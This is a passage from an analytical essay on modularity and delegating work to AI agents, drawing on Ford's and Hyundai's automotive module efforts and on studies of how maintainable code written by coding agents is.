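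Colfer and Baldwin describe three similar successes. Black and Decker and Sony built their modular product ranges this way, and a software team in a licence dispute modularised its platform to isolate the affected code. In all four cases a close-knit team inside one company did the redesign, and managers made it a top priority. Black and Decker's redesign required intense cooperation between several departments. Dividing the product into modules was itself tightly coupled work, done by people who could see the whole product.

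Other companies divided their work before they understood it. Colfer and Baldwin found this premature modularisation in 10 of the 64 studies of firms' performance they reviewed. Four of the ten concerned work inside a firm, and six concerned suppliers. These firms had followed the usual advice to organise around modules, but the modules were mostly not independent, and teams that relied on each other's work had no easy way to coordinate.

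A detailed specification doesn't prevent this, as Chrysler found with the Jeep's windscreen wipers. Firms sometimes undo the division. In British construction, specialist firms merged because dependencies in the building process remained unresolved.

### Ford's nineteen modules

Ford's attempt is especially well documented. *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and 'Modularity'-as-Frame* (MacDuffie, 2013) draws on interviews with Ford's managers and engineers, and with a supplier, between 1999 and 2001.

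Carmakers already used modules, but had chosen them to make assembly easier. Each module was a large group of neighbouring parts, such as a seat or an instrument panel. Workers could put it together away from the main line, test it, and install it in one step. Suppliers with lower wages later took over much of this work.

These boundaries suited assembly much better than design. An instrument panel contains parts of the steering, heating, entertainment and safety systems. Most of these systems also need parts elsewhere in the car, so engineers can't design the panel in isolation. They also can't fully assess noise and vibration until the whole car exists.

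Ford's chief executive wanted suppliers to design modules as well as build them, as suppliers in the computer industry did. A task force divided the car into 19 modules. Visteon, a parts maker that Ford had spun off, designed a new instrument panel and claimed it weighed 44% less, cost 20% less and had 30% fewer defects than the old kind.

The panel passed Ford's initial tests, then failed all the tests under extreme conditions. Its flat wiring didn't meet the requirements for temperature and vibration. Visteon had also put a hinge on the panel so that mechanics could open it to replace circuit boards, but a Ford engineer couldn't see how anyone would open it with the windscreen in the way.

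Other modules had different problems. A front-end module would have saved 20 pounds, but the layout of the assembly plant didn't allow workers to install it in one step. Ford found no supplier that could both design and build the whole door module. The chief engineer of one new car had planned to use all 19 modules but used none. "There's no point in modularity for its own sake," he told the interviewers. Ford disbanded the task force in 2001.

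Ford also struggled to evaluate suppliers' proposals for modules, because its engineers and buyers were experts on individual components. One engineer admitted that Ford didn't know how to do it. The purchasing department asked Visteon to break its panel down into components again so that specialists could check the costs. Redividing work can therefore make it harder to check, at least for a while, because people's expertise follows the old division. If a company combines invoicing and deliveries into one job for an AI agent, the people who used to check one or the other may each be able to judge only half of the result.

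Ford had its engineers monitor Visteon's, and Visteon saw this as paying for the same work twice. MacDuffie thinks the overlap was probably necessary, and that earlier and more frequent contact might have exposed the panel's faults before the design was finished.

Resistance to change is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure, since Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) find that carmakers themselves led the efforts to transform their industry. Other events also mattered. Ford was dealing with a scandal over Explorer cars that rolled over after tyre failures, and its chief executive, who had championed modules, left in October 2001. Investigators thought an interaction between the designs of the car and its tyres was the most likely cause of the accidents, even though a tyre seems like one of a car's most separable parts.

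### Hyundai's slower approach

Hyundai used the same kind of assembly-based module but started with only three. Its supplier Mobis had once been a division of the same conglomerate, and it became Hyundai Motor's largest shareholder. At first Mobis just assembled components as a Hyundai plant would have done. It then worked closely with Hyundai and gradually moved to more integrated designs that weighed less and had fewer parts.

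Other factors complicate the comparison with Ford. Mobis was Hyundai's only supplier of modules, had guaranteed orders, and could pay for research out of its profitable spare-parts business. Workers at the Mobis plant that MacDuffie visited in Korea earned about two-thirds as much as those at Hyundai's nearby plant, so the modules could have saved money even if the designs had not improved. Still, Hyundai gave its engineers years to learn how the modules affected one another, while Ford expected the benefits almost immediately.

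MacDuffie explains the difference by distinguishing *modularity*, a property that a design has to some degree, from *modularisation*, the process in which engineers discover dependencies and learn to manage them. Ford tried to achieve modularity by defining the modules, while Hyundai started with modularisation and then achieved some modularity. MacDuffie cites research on air conditioners that found the same order, with modular designs emerging from close cooperation between firms.

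An existing division of work is therefore valuable mainly for what people learned while making and using it. Netscape's team could make a new division because it already had the whole program. A company that divides work it doesn't understand can write long specifications and still leave out important dependencies.

AI agents could make this learning much faster. An agent can divide a program, run all the parts together, and try a different division if they fail. But it can learn only as fast as the dependencies become visible. A software test may expose one within minutes, while a link between two departments' accounts may not appear until the end of the year.

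### Building on code that agents wrote

Agents might gradually damage even a good division. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agents' code is harder to build on. They started with 1,377 programming tasks from real projects and removed the contents of the functions that each task involved. An agent rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept only versions that passed all the tests of the program's existing behaviour. The agent then attempted the original task twice, once on its own version of the code and once on the human version.

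They could compare all four models on 406 of the tasks. Combining the results from the different benchmarks gives these success rates:

| Model | On human code | On agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 46% |
| GLM 4.7 | 52% | 43% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 47% |

The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Claude did 6 points better on agent code on the smallest benchmark, but that was a difference of one task out of 16. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for restructuring. The larger drop for restructuring is a problem for anyone who plans to let agents write code quickly now and reorganise it later, though only 70 of the tasks involved restructuring alone.

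Changes in how a function handled errors or unsuitable input predicted which version of the inherited code would lead to success, while standard measures of the code's length or complexity didn't. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version carried on with a blank. Among tasks that succeeded on only one version, the odds that it was the human one were 1.8 times as high when the agent had made a change like this.

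These changes affect the interface. A function's tests may cover only ordinary input, while other parts of the program rely on how it behaves when something goes wrong. The agents kept the functions' names and inputs, so the program looked as modular as before, but some functions no longer did what later work needed. This is only part of the explanation, since a language model traced a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change.

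The penalty may also be smaller for newer models. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, newer models were almost as successful at building on agent code that had passed hidden tests as they were at building on human code. Patel and colleagues ran each task only once and followed the code through only one later change, so they couldn't tell whether the damage accumulates.

Whether work can be made modular probably also depends on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code from five agents and from people. Claude Code's typical contribution nested instructions four levels deep, compared with three for the others, but the differences in nesting accounted for only about 1% of the variation. *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) finds that AI-generated software has its own pattern of defects, so checks designed around human mistakes may miss some of them.

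### Does delegation wear away modularity?

Patel and colleagues studied single changes, while *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects. It compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Most adopters began using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted.

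Both figures are project totals, so they rise as a project gains code. After the researchers adjusted for project size and development speed, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. This is much smaller than the unadjusted increase, but it suggests that the code was somewhat more complicated than what people would have written.

The added warnings and complexity seem to have helped slow the projects down again, since the researchers estimate that both reduce how much code a project adds later. But they probably aren't the whole reason, because complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel out the gain in speed. The researchers think some developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects remained faster in months when their developers were still adjusting Cursor's settings.

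These results don't show that delegation makes software less modular. The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow, partly by counting conditions inside other conditions. Code can become harder to follow inside each module while the links between modules stay the same. A better test would compare propagation cost before and after a project adopts agents. The study also covers early tools and open-source projects, which may review code less strictly than companies do, as He and colleagues point out.

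Researchers should have plenty of newer material, since *Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability* collected 4.4 million pull requests written by ten agents. Xia and Miller (2026) argue in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that developers of coding agents should aim for code that projects will accept and that stays secure and maintainable.

Agents can also improve the code they work on, and in the *RefactorPlatform* experiments they completed most of the restructuring tasks. Whether such work is worthwhile depends on how often somebody will change the code again. In the experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt, agents used 7 to 8% fewer tokens per task on cleaner code, so a cleanup that used as many tokens as ten ordinary tasks would need well over a hundred later tasks to save that many. That experiment did not change the programs' architecture,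 though, and better boundaries between modules might save more.

### Preparing other work for agents

Outside software, companies would first have to write much of what agents need. Microsoft, which sells AI tools to businesses, argued in 2026 that departments such as legal, finance and marketing should define good work in measurable terms and let agents test their results against that standard. In its view, delegating before the standard is ready lets quality problems build up unnoticed.

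That advice is sensible, but Ford's experience suggests that a specification can miss dependencies its writers don't understand. Ford had written definitions, cost targets and demanding tests, but a senior executive admitted that neither Ford nor its suppliers really understood how the electronics in an instrument panel should interact with the rest of the car. A legal department could write a clear specification for reviewing contracts without realising that the sales team relies on the reviewer to mention which customers are in a dispute. An agent's reviews would then meet the specification, but the sales team would no longer get those warnings.

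Microsoft also presents software development as a model for every other department. Ford's executives drew a similar comparison with the computer industry, which MacDuffie thinks misled them because personal computers are unusually modular. Software could be just as unusual compared with other office work, since programmers can often test a change in minutes and undo it if it fails. Microsoft's suggestion to start where people can correct agents clearly and often is closer to what Hyundai did.

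### How redesign distorts the evidence

If companies rewrite work to suit agents, a survey could find a strong link between modularity and AI use even where the earlier division made no difference. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, 50 modular and 50 tightly coupled. It gives agents ten tasks from each group, but first divides the ten coupled ones into modules with clear interfaces. The result depends on when somebody measures the tasks:

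| Tasks | Number | Done by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Modular before the redesign | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Tightly coupled before the redesign | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Modular afterwards | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| Tightly coupled afterwards | 40 | 0 |

A researcher who studied the company after the redesign would find agents doing only modular work. That would fit the claim that agents need modular work, since the company presumably had a reason to divide the coupled tasks. But it would be no evidence that work has to be modular before a company decides to delegate it, and it wouldn't show what the redesign cost.

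The bias can also go the other way. If agents tangle the code they work on, some tasks that were modular when the company delegated them will look tightly coupled later. Failed attempts to make work modular may not appear in the data. Someone who counted the modules in Ford's finished cars, for example, would miss the ones that its engineers tried and rejected.

At the company that told its 802 developers to double their output, adopting AI clearly raised output only in the newer repositories. The newer code may have been more modular, or developers may have organised it with AI in mind, or both, and it is hard to tell which.

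Researchers could avoid much of this by recording how work is divided before agents take it over, and by also following the tasks that companies tried to divide and gave up on. For software, they could make that record afterwards, because version histories preserve the code from before anyone used an agent.
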